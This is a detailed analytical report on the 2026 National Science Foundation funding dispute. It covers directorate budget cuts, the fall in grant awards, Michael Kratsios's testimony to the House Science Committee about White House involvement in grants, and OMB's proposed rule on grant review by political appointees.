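The best evidence was a memo that the journal Science obtained in June. *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* (Mervis, 2026) reported that the head of a unit in NSF's mathematical and physical sciences directorate sent it to program managers on June 18. The memo put the unit's budget for the year at 30 percent below its FY2025 level of about $260 million, a loss of roughly $78 million. Mervis also found that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic science programs by 20 to 30 percent or more, although its total budget had fallen by only 3 percent.

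According to van Deelen (2026), summarising the Science report in Eos, the memo also contained instructions for managers to "pull back any award recommendations in the queue" and not tell researchers about the changes. She adds that the biology directorate lost $200 million.

Congress had passed NSF's budget in January, but the unit did not learn its share until mid-June. OMB, the White House budget office, issues approvals called apportionments that control when agencies can use their appropriations. One of these, published as OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*, records that NSF sent OMB its FY2026 spending plan on June 12, six days before the memo. The cuts may well have been part of that plan, but the dates do not show whether NSF, OMB or OSTP proposed them.

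In her opening statement, Lofgren cited "multiple credible reports" that the administration was "taxing" up to 30 percent of each research directorate's funds to create a "slush fund". The memo supports the 30 percent figure for one unit, not for a whole directorate. Mervis reported rumours that NSF was withholding $1 billion or more of the $8.1 billion that Congress had approved for its eight directorates. One billion dollars is about 12 percent of that total, whereas a 30 percent cut to every directorate would have been $2.4 billion. Lofgren said "up to", but her wording could easily suggest that every directorate was losing close to a third of its money.

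There was less agreement about where the money was going. Mervis's unnamed sources suspected it was for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative that NSF had launched in May. NSF plans to give perhaps half a dozen independent teams up to $300 million each over six years to turn discoveries into products and industries. It had not explained how it would pay for this, and van Deelen notes that the FY2026 budget contained no money for X-Labs. Lofgren quoted Nature as describing a $1.5 billion project that OSTP had conceived. Because the amounts match, the two journals may have been describing the same project or overlapping ones, but NSF had confirmed neither account.

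### Grand Research Challenges

On July 24, two days after the hearing, Nature reported on an OSTP-led initiative called Grand Research Challenges. According to the Democrats' letter, the article said that $300 million from NSF's mathematical and physical sciences was going to the programme. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) cites Nature for a larger sum, $1 billion of NSF's budget that the White House was withholding for the project. The figures are compatible if the $300 million was one directorate's share. The programme is separate from the Genesis Mission's National Science and Technology Challenges, despite the similar name.

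Lofgren and Whitesides wrote to Kratsios on August 6 that the article confirmed the rumours behind their questions. They accused him of choosing "to apparently mislead the Committee". They found it "incomprehensible" that he had not known about his own office's programme, and took his remark about "grand challenges" as a mocking reference to the programme's name.

The remark is weak evidence, because scientists and officials have used the phrase "grand challenges" for decades and Kratsios had just published a report urging the government to take on national challenges. His claim not to know the details is harder to accept. If Nature was right that OSTP led the project, Kratsios, as the office's director, should at least have known that the project existed and roughly what it was for. But he may have meant only that he didn't know how NSF was finding the money.

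The two Democrats asked for a briefing by August 14. They wanted an explanation of the programme, a breakdown of its funding and a full account of OSTP's part in NSF's internal processes. They acknowledged that, as members of the minority, they could not compel him to testify. The letter is dated August 6, but Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office announced on August 10, in *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money* (2026), that they had sent it "yesterday", which would have left OSTP only five days to respond.

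No reply or briefing appears to be public. On September 11, four weeks after the deadline, Lofgren attacked NSF's new direction in a statement, *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives* (2026). She promised oversight "in the months to come" but didn't mention a reply or a briefing.

### Following the money

The dispute combines three claims: that NSF's directorates lost money, that the money went to a programme led by OSTP, and that the White House counted it toward the Genesis Mission pledge. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, weaker for the second and weakest for the third.

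There is strong evidence that the directorates lost money. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, an analysis published on December 1, compares NSF's current plan for FY2026 with its spending in FY2024. Congress gave NSF's main research account the same amount in both years, $7,176.5 million, so a smaller appropriation cannot explain the losses.

| Part of NSF | Change from FY2024 to FY2026 |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | −40% |
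| Biology | −27% |
| Geosciences (without polar research) | −22% |
| Engineering | −17% |
| All six traditional research directorates | −16% (−$860 million) |
| Technology, Innovation and Partnerships | +46% (+$283 million) |

The $860 million is reasonably close to Lofgren's "nearly $1 billion", though she may have been using a different baseline. The six directorates are the four in the table plus computing and the mathematical and physical sciences.

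The evidence that this money went to an OSTP programme is more limited. Nature's reporting suggests that it did, as do the sources that the Democrats describe as "well corroborated", but the committee's documents are not public. Widder's figures only partly fit the claim. The technology directorate, which runs X-Labs, gained $283 million, about a third of what the other six lost. Most of the rest went to polar research, "mission support" and a budget line called Integrative Activities. Some of that money could be set aside for Grand Research Challenges, but Widder does not identify any that is.

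Some of the money may also not have been committed yet. In the apportionment, OMB estimated that $1.7 billion of NSF's research money would remain uncommitted when the new fiscal year began on October 1, well above the roughly $1 billion that NSF reportedly ended up with. NSF could have planned to spend money on a White House project without having awarded any of it. But slow grantmaking would also leave money unspent, so the balance alone doesn't show that officials were saving it for Kratsios.

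There is no direct evidence that the Genesis Mission pledge included money taken from the directorates. NSF announced its contributions openly, and nobody disputed that it was paying for part of the mission, but the contributions don't show which programs had lost money as a result.

An overlap is still possible. If NSF moved money from biology to another part of the research account and then spent it on a Genesis project, the same dollars would be both a loss to biologists and part of the pledge. To rule that out, NSF would have to publish the directorate and budget year of the money used for each Genesis award, and the White House would have to publish what it counted toward the $5 billion.

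### Was it illegal?

Lofgren said in her opening statement that taxing the directorates would be "entirely illegal" and "in direct contravention" of the law Congress passed in January. Whether she was right depends on how NSF moved the money and on the law's exact wording.

Most of NSF's research directorates share a single appropriation, Research and Related Activities. Moving money within an appropriation, for example from biology to technology, is called reprogramming, and agencies can generally do it unless Congress has restricted it. Moving money to a different appropriation or another agency is a transfer, which needs specific permission in law. The Democrats objected that Congress had not appropriated the money to OSTP. That objection would be strong if NSF had sent OSTP the money, but there would be no transfer if NSF made the awards itself for a programme that OSTP had designed.

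Congress limits reprogramming. The yearly spending laws that cover NSF normally require an agency to notify the House and Senate appropriations committees 15 days before making larger changes, such as starting a new program, cutting an existing one by 10 percent, or increasing one by more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less. In the FY2024 law, this requirement is in section 505. An agency can make smaller changes without telling Congress.

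If the FY2026 law has the same clause, NSF would have to notify the appropriations committees of a new programme worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It would most likely have to notify them of a 27 percent cut to biology too, although it could dispute whether a whole directorate counts as a "program, project or activity", the clause's usual term. The committees cannot veto a change just by objecting. Since the notice does not go to the Science Committee, Lofgren might not have known if NSF had given it.

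Her best legal argument rests on a more specific instruction for FY2026 that "No [NSF] directorate shall receive more than a 5 percent reduction" from its FY2024 level. Widder finds that all six traditional directorates have been cut by more than that. Together they lost almost $600 million more than 5 percent cuts would have taken.

Sources differ on where this instruction appears. Van Deelen quotes a social media post that places it in the final appropriations bill, while Widder attributes it to the "final 2026 spending agreement". Lawmakers often put such instructions in an explanatory statement published alongside a bill, and the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that instructions in these statements do not legally bind an agency when the law itself simply provides a lump sum. If the 5 percent limit is in the law, NSF's plan appears to violate it. If the limit is only in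 the statement, NSF defied Congress's wishes but did not necessarily break the law. The public evidence therefore does not justify Lofgren's description of the practice as "entirely illegal", though it may turn out to be right.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 separately requires the president to notify Congress when he delays spending appropriated money, and bars him from delaying it simply because he prefers a different policy. But ordinary administrative delays do not violate the act, and NSF has until September 30, 2027 to commit its FY2026 research money. Anyone alleging a violation would have to show that officials deliberately withheld the money and were not just slow to award it.

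In November, researchers sued NSF over its plan to phase out the office that pays for 64 percent of American social science research, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*. The case is about closing the office, not moving its money to a White House project, but a ruling could help define how much NSF can change without asking Congress.

### The administration's defence

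NSF has said little about the missing money. It declined to comment to Science in June and to Zhang in September. When Quinn asked why NSF was behind on grants, a spokesperson replied but gave no information (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*).

The administration has instead defended the kind of research it wants to fund. Kratsios's "Golden Age" report calls for more support for start-ups, nonprofits, independent research organisations and X-Labs. In an open letter in September, NSF's acting head, Brian Stone, described a "portfolio approach", in which NSF would choose the type of award to suit the research. Some problems need a large team for several years and cannot be solved with a small grant to one professor. Stone also said that a new Office of Metascience would test NSF's new initiatives and end those that do not work.

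This is a reasonable argument for some larger awards, and Lofgren accepted part of it at the hearing. It does not explain why NSF would cut existing programs mid-year, or why a manager would tell staff not to tell researchers about the cuts. Julia Phillips, a former member of the National Science Board, also objected to the purpose of the change. She told Mervis that NSF exists to support discovery research, "which is also the basis for any new technology", and that the change reflected "a total lack of understanding of how science is done".

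NSF still plans to fund basic science. In August, it invited proposals for more than $1.5 billion of foundational research, which is unrelated to the disputed $1.5 billion project. But Zhang notes that the award estimates in NSF's FY2027 calls depend on future appropriations, so they do not replace what the directorates lost in FY2026.

Republicans on the Science Committee answered more directly at a June hearing, saying that the total amount NSF had issued that year was "very commensurate" with earlier years. By mid-September that was no longer accurate, if it ever had been. Quinn reports that NSF had obligated $6.3 billion, 22 percent less than the $8.1 billion of a year before. Even if the totals had matched, NSF could have been giving the same amount to far fewer researchers.

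## Why were fewer research grants being awarded?

George Whitesides brought two posters to the hearing. According to Kuo, one showed that NSF had awarded 55 percent fewer grants than at the same point in 2024. The other showed a 30 percent fall in grant money, to the lowest level in six years. Whitesides said that early-career applicants and small laboratories lose out when awards concentrate into "fewer, bigger grants". Kratsios had just told the committee that he wanted to prioritise young scientists, so Whitesides asked him what was going on.

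Kratsios told him to ask NSF, FedScoop reports, though he also promised to find out and report back. When Whitesides pressed him further, he said the administration was making sure NSF's selections were in line with the president's budget. Kuo describes this answer more broadly, as a need to align grants with the administration. Kratsios then said the pace had to be "responsible" but he wanted the numbers to rise: "I'll do everything that I possibly can to help move that line."

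Kratsios had some warning of the question. Whitesides had used the same data source at a committee hearing in late June, according to AIP's *The Week of June 29, 2026* (2026). When House Science Committee Democrats wrote to him two weeks after the July hearing, they did not mention a follow-up answer.

### What the posters counted

The figures came from Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks federal research grants. It has a few paid staff, funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and an anonymous donor, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026). Its staff openly oppose the administration's science policy, but they work from public records that anyone can check.

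Grant Witness' *Methods for Funding Curves* explains that the project measures grants and money differently. It counts each grant once, by its start date, and leaves out grants that moved with a researcher to a new university. It calculates money from the government's public spending database, adding up everything NSF obligates during the year and subtracting anything NSF takes back. That total includes new instalments on grants from earlier years.

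The posters show that NSF was obligating more money for each new grant it made, but the new grants themselves may not have been much bigger, because some of the money may have gone to older grants. Suppose NSF had made 100 grants and obligated $100 million by July 2024. On Whitesides's figures, it would have made 45 grants and obligated $70 million by July 2026, so the average obligated per new grant would have risen 56 percent, from $1 million to about $1.56 million. But if $40 million in each year had gone to older grants, the new ones would have averaged $600,000 in 2024 and $667,000 in 2026, an increase of only 11 percent.

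Other evidence on grant size is mixed. NSF spokesperson Michael England told Physics Today that the agency was focusing on "longer awards with larger funding amounts", which supports Whitesides. In physics, however, Zhang found that total funding had fallen more steeply than the number of grants, so the average grant had shrunk.

### How the year ended

NSF made up part of its shortfall in awards after the hearing. It finished FY2026 with 6,218 awards, according to AIP, 43 percent fewer than the 10,937 it made in FY2024. The table combines AIP's year-end figures with early-July figures from Agarwal's *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Association of American Universities, 2026). Both sources use Grant Witness data.

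| | FY2021–24 average | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards by July 5 | 5,865 | 3,744 | 2,179 |
| Awards in the full year | about 11,380 | 8,647 | 6,218 |
| Money obligated by July 5 | $3.4 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Money obligated in the full year | not given | $8.3 billion | $6.4 billion |

The July figures don't fully support the Democrats' letter, which put NSF 30 to 40 percent behind the previous year "on getting money out the door". NSF was 42 percent behind on awards but only about 19 percent behind on money. The letter cites a Grant Witness post from June 30, which may have measured the money for new awards alone. Agarwal reports that NSF officials had privately told universities that spending had almost caught up with the year before, but the agency ended the year 23 percent behind.

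The size of the unspent balance is uncertain. AIP puts it at more than $1 billion and cites a New York Times figure of $1.4 billion. Both are below OMB's earlier estimate.

NSF can still award this money until September 30, 2027, but Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Physics Today that NSF has traditionally obligated its money in the first year. Good Science Project's *US science agencies have money; can they spend it?* warns that a large carried-over balance can be hard to spend without more staff. Such a balance can also give an administration a pretext to ask Congress to cancel the money (a rescission).

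### Two falls with different causes

The number of awards fell by about 2,300 in FY2025 and by another 2,400 in FY2026. NSF spent essentially its whole appropriation in FY2025, so a lack of money cannot explain that year's drop.

A change in how NSF pays for grants better explains the drop. NSF can fund a grant in full at the start or in yearly instalments. A three-year grant of $600,000 uses $200,000 of this year's budget if NSF funds it by instalments, but all $600,000 if NSF funds it upfront, so the same budget starts a third as many grants. NSF can also pay the later instalments of existing grants early, which uses up money without starting any new research.

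Ross (2026), in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*, says the administration did this with grants "already in the pipeline". Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, calculated that the full expected budgets of NSF's new FY2025 grants came to about $6 billion, over 25 percent less than the year before, although NSF had spent about $8.2 billion. The number of awards fell by 21 percent, so the new grants were probably no bigger on average than before.

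Scientists who receive their third year of funding early don't have to worry about the next budget. Paying early also frees up money in later years, so the fall in new grants should be partly temporary if NSF's budget holds. If Congress cuts the budget instead, the cut would be easier to carry out because NSF would have fewer old commitments.

But early payment can't explain why NSF obligated $1.9 billion less in FY2026, because it increases the amount an agency obligates. In FY2025 NSF obligated about $960,000 for each new award. At that rate, the $6.4 billion it obligated in FY2026 would have funded about 6,670 awards. So the drop in obligations accounts for roughly 2,000 of the 2,400 awards lost that year, and the higher amount obligated per award accounts for the rest.

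### Was NSF slow, or was it holding money back?

NSF had good reasons to be slow in FY2026, after the autumn shutdown and the loss of about a third of its staff. One university official told AAU that proposals NSF had selected for funding were waiting an average of 395 days. According to Agarwal, university researchers blamed delays in receiving money on the loss of professional staff.

Staff losses don't explain the end of the fiscal year very well, though. NSF obligated $4.2 billion between July 5 and September 30, about two thirds of its total for the year, so it could still commit money quickly. By September 17 it had made about 6,200 awards and obligated $6.3 billion, according to Quinn, but it added very little in the last two weeks. Scott Delaney, another co-founder of Grant Witness, told Quinn that contacts at NSF considered the agency effectively done for the year. Awards usually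 slow down in September, but NSF does not usually have more than $1 billion left when they do.

NSF later said it had held money back deliberately. AIP reports that England told The New York Times that NSF had "carried over funds to invest in agency priorities" that matched wider administration initiatives. This is the strongest evidence on the FY2026 slowdown because it comes from the agency itself, and it makes the unspent balance harder to attribute to ordinary administrative delay. England did not say how much of the balance NSF had held back deliberately, or name the initiatives.

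NSF made 45 percent fewer grants in FY2026 than its average for FY2021 to FY2024, close to the reduction it had reportedly planned. Zhang cites a Nature report that the agency intended to make 46 percent fewer, mainly because the White House was withholding money.

Withholding also slowed grants before anyone knew how much money would be missing. Mervis reports that program managers are cautious about recommending awards until they know their budgets, and some units learned theirs only in mid-June. NSF made no awards from June 4 to June 12, according to Grant Witness (2026), which found no precedent for such a pause in the modern era. NSF sent OMB its spending plan on the last day of the pause, so it may have stopped making awards while it settled its budget.

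Kratsios's explanation, that selections had to match the president's budget, is harder to test. *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* (Miller and Smith, 2026), also written for AAU, says that reviews by political appointees have further delayed funding decisions. NSF has not published how many proposals such checks delayed or stopped. Delays can explain a low count in July, but the checks would lower the total for the year only if they delayed proposals past September or led to rejections. There was a separate dispute at the hearing over who carried out the checks and whether OSTP took part.

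NIH went through the same shutdown and was also slow to award grants early in the year, but it spent its entire budget of about $34 billion for outside research. Ross told AIP that the difference showed the importance of "congressional restraints and directions in appropriations bills". NIH also had a stronger reason to hurry, since most of its money expires after one year.

### Do young scientists and small laboratories lose most?

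NIH's grants offer some support for Whitesides's argument. The agency spent its full budget but made fewer awards in both FY2025 and FY2026, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) from AAMC, an association of medical schools. Between October–April of FY2024 and the same months of FY2026, the number of R01 grants, NIH's standard research award, fell by 24 percent, small exploratory grants by 42 percent, and training and career development awards by 38 percent. These figures cover only part of each year, so some of the missing awards may have come later.

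No similar figures exist for NSF by career stage or laboratory size. But paying existing grants early would hurt newcomers even if no grant got bigger, because the money goes to scientists who already have grants rather than to those applying for their first. Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, told Zhang that an ordinary NSF research grant exists "primarily to pay junior researchers to work on projects". So the total amount of money matters too, since one large grant could employ as many students as several small ones. Concentrating the money would then mostly hurt the heads of small laboratories, while spending less would hurt junior researchers everywhere.

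NSF awarded a record 2,599 graduate research fellowships in 2026, up from 1,500 the year before, but these fellowships do not fund the laboratories where the students work. Scientific American reports that NSF also stopped accepting applications from second-year graduate students, who had been eligible for decades. In NSF's September letter, Stone listed "exceptional students" and early-career researchers among the agency's investments.

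### Fewer places for PhD students

Lofgren used PhD admissions to argue that the damage had already begun. She cited a 15 percent fall in acceptances, which combined falls of 17 percent for international students and 13 percent for Americans. AAU collected the figures from 55 of its member universities. The University of Arizona, one of the 55, explains that the figures count offers of admission. Its own offers rose by 1 percent.

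Miller and Smith, both AAU vice presidents, say the cuts "can be linked directly" to uncertainty about federal research money. AAU represents universities that depend on that money, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its application figures help to test it. Applications from Americans rose by 3 percent while offers to them fell by 13 percent, so an American applicant's chance of an offer fell by about 16 percent. A lack of interest cannot explain the drop in offers, so universities had fewer places, or at least were less willing to fill them.

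International applications, by contrast, fell more than offers did (21 percent compared with 17 percent), so applicants had a slightly better chance than the year before. The drop in applications could explain the whole fall in international offers. Miller and Smith suggest that immigration policy and recruitment by other countries have reduced interest. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) also found fewer international applications and offers.

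Some direct evidence shows that federal money affected the number of graduate places. Physics departments that enrolled fewer graduate students in fall 2025 most often gave lost or uncertain federal funding as the reason, according to APS News (2026). Miller and Smith report that some universities now require departments to have enough research support, from federal or other sources, before admitting PhD students. But Lofgren's claim that the declines were "across the board" in science and engineering was too broad, because an AIP survey found that recruitment of American students in physics and astronomy for fall 2026 was comparatively stable.

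None of these figures isolates NSF's effect, because universities were also reacting to cancelled grants, the proposed budget cuts and delays at NIH. Universities make most PhD offers between January and April, so the offers for fall 2026 came before NSF's units learned of their smaller budgets in June. Any effect of those smaller budgets on admissions would appear in fall 2027 at the earliest.

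## Did the White House choose which proposals were funded?

Before asking about the missing money, Lofgren displayed a chart that she said a source at NSF had given committee Democrats the week before. According to FedScoop, the chart showed NSF's workflow for a funding opportunity, with one section labelled "Coordination with DOGE and WH take place outside of workflow". DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, and WH is the White House. Lofgren said the chart seemed to confirm months of rumours that the White House was "directly interfering" with NSF's operations.

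The chart is weak evidence about who chose the funded proposals. A funding opportunity is a call for proposals that NSF publishes before anyone applies. The White House could help write a call for quantum research and then leave program officers and outside reviewers to choose among the applicants. Kratsios could therefore deny that the White House chose proposals without contradicting the chart.

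Influence over calls for proposals still matters, because a call sets the subject, the size of the awards and the rules on who may apply. An ecologist can't win money from a program that funds only quantum sensors. The phrase "outside of workflow" is also concerning. If it means that NSF's normal records leave out these contacts, its staff might struggle to find out who asked for a change. But it could also just mean that another office handled them. It isn't clear who drew the chart or when.

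NSF has been open about following the White House's lead on calls for proposals. Stone wrote in his September letter, published by NSF, that the agency was consolidating its funding opportunities and that its direction was "consistent with the ambitious vision" of Kratsios's report. Lofgren replied in a statement from House Science Committee Democrats that she did not know why Stone and Kratsios thought they could make such changes without Congress. But presidents set research priorities every year, and an agency can follow them without letting the White House choose its grants.

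### Kratsios's denials

Kratsios told Lofgren that "the White House is not involved in which proposals get funding" at NSF. Taken literally, this means that no one in the White House, including its budget office, picks or vetoes proposals. The statement does not cover decisions made before or after that choice, such as setting priorities, writing calls for proposals, dividing money among directorates and cancelling grants. He described OSTP as a conduit for the president's science priorities. COSSA reports that Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon and other Democrats also asked whether White House officials took part in reviewing proposals.

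Whitesides then said Democrats had information that contradicted Kratsios's earlier testimony, and asked whether Kratsios still maintained that no one at OSTP played a role in individual NSF grant approvals. House Science Committee Democrats transcribed the exchange in their August letter, which omits part of Whitesides's first question.

Kratsios replied, "I am not personally involved in any individual grant approvals." That would be true even if his deputies had approved every NSF grant. Whitesides pointed out that he had asked a different question.

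Kratsios then said he was "not aware of anyone at OSTP" working on individual approvals, had never asked for it and "would never condone that". His denial covers a review he ordered or knew about, but not one his staff carried out without telling him. OSTP is a small office, so a regular review of NSF grants would have been hard to hide from him, though one staff member could more easily have looked over an occasional list.

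Whitesides warned him that "it is a felony to testify falsely before Congress". Kratsios answered that he knew the law, and insisted that "no one at OSTP is involved in individual grant-level decisions". This was his strongest denial, because he no longer limited it to what he knew, and the wording is broad enough to cover advising on a grant, blocking it or cancelling it. But moments earlier he had said only that he was unaware of anyone involved, and he had no time to check in between. His answer also did not cover OMB or the rest of the White House.

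Whitesides tried once more, asking whether anyone at OSTP was involved in "some kind of grouping of grant decisions". Kratsios said he didn't know what that was, but that OSTP was "certainly not involved" when NSF made "an individual grant for a particular research project". Whitesides called this "a little squishy".

Kratsios had some excuse, because "grouping" is not a standard term at NSF and Whitesides did not define it. Whitesides might have meant a case in which NSF sent OSTP a list of, say, 40 grants it planned to make, and OSTP told it to hold back the 12 on climate. Nobody at OSTP would have judged a particular project, but 12 projects would have lost their money. Kratsios's flat denial about "grant-level decisions" arguably rules this out, but his reply about groupings does not. Whitesides might have learned more by asking whether anyone at OSTP had seen a list of planned NSF awards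 before NSF made them.

### The law on false testimony

Whitesides probably had in mind section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement to the federal government, even when not under oath. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. Perjury is a separate felony that applies to sworn testimony. In Congress, apart from administrative matters, section 1001 covers statements in an "investigation or review" conducted under a committee's authority. Lawyers could argue over whether a budget hearing qualifies.

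The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it is evasive and misleading, and that the questioner has to press for a clear answer. Several appeals courts have applied the same reasoning to section 1001.

When Whitesides pressed him, Kratsios stated clearly that no one at OSTP was involved. To prosecute him for that statement, the government would have to prove that someone at OSTP had taken part in a grant decision and that Kratsios knew it. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, is unlikely to try. But the usual five-year time limit on federal prosecutions would run until July 2031, more than two years into the next presidential term.

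### What the Democrats had

In June, Whitesides suggested that NSF grants had slowed because political appointees at OSTP were approving them, and NSF declined to comment, AIP reported. After the hearing, he told FedScoop that Kratsios's answers contradicted "a very reliable source" who had told Democrats that grants had gone to OSTP for approval at some point in the past year.

Whitesides also cited Kratsios's testimony that the administration was making sure NSF's selections matched the president's budget. But NSF had no political officials to do the checking. "Someone's making decisions," Whitesides said. "Somebody's doing that. Who's doing it?"

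NSF may have been doing the checks internally, since its chief science officer has to sign award recommendations. That would explain the checks without any role for OSTP, but it wouldn't show who told the officer what to look for.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Research at Risk*, written by a former OSTP official, says that because NSF has no political appointees, officials at OMB and OSTP would "presumably" approve its grants under OMB's proposed grant rule. The rule has not taken effect, so this prediction isn't evidence of what happened in 2026. The writer says that in the OSTP job they would have been "appalled at even the idea" of approving every NSF award.

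In a letter two weeks after the hearing, the Democrats made a more cautious claim than Whitesides had. Citing documents held by the committee, they wrote that OSTP was influencing NSF's decisions, "certainly" on funding notices and "potentially on at least a subset of grant decisions". If those documents had clearly shown OSTP approving grants, the Democrats would probably not have written "potentially".

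Outsiders can check Kratsios's words against the hearing recording, but they can't read the committee's documents or judge how the unnamed source knew about the approvals. The source may have seen an email sending grants to OSTP or only heard about it from a colleague.

Emails between NSF and OSTP could settle the question, especially any with lists of planned awards. So could NSF's files on proposals that its division directors recommended but the agency never funded. NSF and OSTP are both subject to the Freedom of Information Act, although they can withhold some internal discussions. The Act does not cover the president's closest staff.

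The committee's Democrats will be able to compel testimony after their party takes control of Congress on January 3. Lofgren, who is expected to chair the committee, plans to examine political appointees' role in grant awards, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026).

### A list from "WH"

In October, new documents linked the White House to the cancellation of individual NSF grants, but not to the choice of new ones. Democracy Forward, a legal group that has often challenged the administration in court, obtained NSF messages from April and May 2025 through the Freedom of Information Act. The messages centre on Zachary Terrell, a DOGE affiliate working at NSF.

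On May 19, 2025, Terrell wrote, "WH just sent me a list of misinformation related grants," and added that NSF should terminate them. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that the message's recipient is unclear from the records and that the list is redacted. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether NSF canceled those grants. The correspondence also suggests that Terrell used a list from the Florida governor's office and recommended ending grants in programs that Congress had required NSF to run.

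Whitesides said the documents showed that Kratsios had "tried to mislead Congress, if not outright lie to us". A White House spokesperson denied any contradiction, telling FedScoop that Kratsios was "clearly" speaking for OSTP, the agency he represents before Congress.

That defence fits his answers to Whitesides, which were about OSTP, but not his statement to Lofgren that "the White House" was not involved. Under the spokesperson's reading, that denial would cover only one small office.

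A better defence of what he told Lofgren is that she had asked about funding proposals, and he answered in the present tense. Ending a grant that NSF awarded years ago is a different decision from choosing a new one, and Terrell's message was 14 months old by the hearing. The spokesperson came close to making this argument by describing DOGE's work as "retrospective" and "one-time".

The message would be more damaging if the list came from OSTP, because Kratsios had said that no one there was involved in "individual grant-level decisions", a phrase that could easily include terminations. But "WH" could mean any part of the White House, and the published messages don't appear to identify the sender.

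The records weaken any general assurance that the White House stays out of decisions about particular NSF grants. In May 2025, if Terrell's message was accurate, someone at the White House had picked out grants by topic and asked for their cancellation. The records don't show that anyone did the same with new proposals in 2026.

### Who was in charge at NSF?

Kratsios told lawmakers to ask NSF, but the agency had few leaders with independent authority. Its last confirmed director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned in April 2025 as grant terminations increased. Brian Stone, NSF's chief of staff, then took over the director's duties without Senate confirmation. According to *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026), he oversaw more than a thousand further terminations.

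The National Science Board might have acted as a check. It sets NSF's policies and has traditionally approved the agency's largest awards, and its members normally serve staggered six-year terms, so no president appoints them all at once. But the board had been empty since April, when the Trump administration dismissed its members. One of them disclosed the dismissals, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*. Alondra Nelson had already resigned from the board in May 2025. She wrote that Terrell had watched its private deliberations by video.

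Career staff run NSF's scientific divisions. *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the agency appointed seven "directorate heads" and moved its "rotators", scientists on temporary loan from universities and other institutions, out of supervisory jobs. Career officials can judge proposals without political guidance, but with no confirmed director or board above them, they would have found it harder to refuse a White House request.

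In February 2026, Trump announced Jim O'Neill, a former health official, as his choice for NSF director. O'Neill would be the first NSF director who is neither a scientist nor an engineer, according to a Nature report cited in *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* (Quinn, 2026). Scientific organisations called for a public confirmation hearing, but the Senate never scheduled one.

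Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, cancelled the vote on O'Neill he had planned for November 18 and opposed the nomination. His objections were about O'Neill's time as acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not about NSF. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that the White House appeared to still support O'Neill, but that any vote would probably happen in the next Senate, which Democrats will lead.

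Stone plans to leave at the end of December, and his acting chief of staff, Rebecca Keiser, was due to leave at the end of October. According to a staff memo quoted by Zhang, NSF's leaders will be "working closely with the White House" to find another acting director if the Senate has not confirmed O'Neill by January 1.

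## Who should decide on research grants, and who should receive them?

Two months before the hearing, OMB had proposed giving political appointees an open and lasting role in grant awards across the government. Kratsios defended that proposal to the committee. He also promoted his own Golden Age report, which calls for moving federal research money away from established institutions, mainly universities.

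### The proposed grant rule

On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies, including the National Science Foundation, proposed new rules for managing federal grants. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would rewrite the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide grant rules. It would also cover many grants outside science, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it would not apply to disaster recovery grants or to some grants that Congress awards by law.

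The biggest change for researchers would be a "pre-issuance review". According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), each agency head would name "senior appointees" to check that applications fit the law, the agency's priorities and "the national interest". Where applicable, a discretionary award (one whose recipient the agency chooses) would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

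The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that outside experts would still review proposals, but only as advisers. NSF's reviewers are already advisers, so Scientific American's statement that appointees and "not peer reviewers" would choose the winners overstates the reviewers' present power. The people at NSF who would lose power are mostly program officers and division directors, who are usually scientists themselves. An appointee could reject a proposal that all of them had backed.

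The proposal would also make it easier for agencies to end grants. Under the current rules, an agency may terminate a grant, where the law allows, if the grant no longer serves the program's goals or the agency's priorities. The proposal would let an agency terminate or suspend a grant whenever it finds that doing so is "in the interest of" the agency. A biologist in the second year of a four-year project could lose funding without having done anything wrong.

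Much of this comes from Executive Order 14332, which Trump signed on August 7, 2025. The order already requires agencies to have senior appointees review discretionary grants, and it forbids the appointees to treat reviewers' recommendations as binding in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the rule would write that order and several others into regulation. This would make the policy harder to reverse, because a new president can revoke an executive order with a signature but would normally have to propose another rule and take public comments to undo this one. SSTI points out that OMB's later amendments would also take effect across the government without each agency having to adopt them.

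### Overhead costs

Universities charge the government for overhead, officially called indirect costs, which covers expenses that many projects share, such as buildings, electricity and safety officers. Each university negotiates a rate. At a rate of 50 percent, a project with $200,000 in eligible direct costs brings the university another $100,000.

The August 2025 order tells agencies to prefer institutions with lower overhead rates when proposals are otherwise equal. It also instructs OMB to limit how much grant money goes to facilities and administration. The Congressional Research Service's summary of selected changes does not cover overhead. Even without a cap, the order's preference could matter, because universities with expensive laboratories tend to have high rates and would lose ties to institutions with lower ones.

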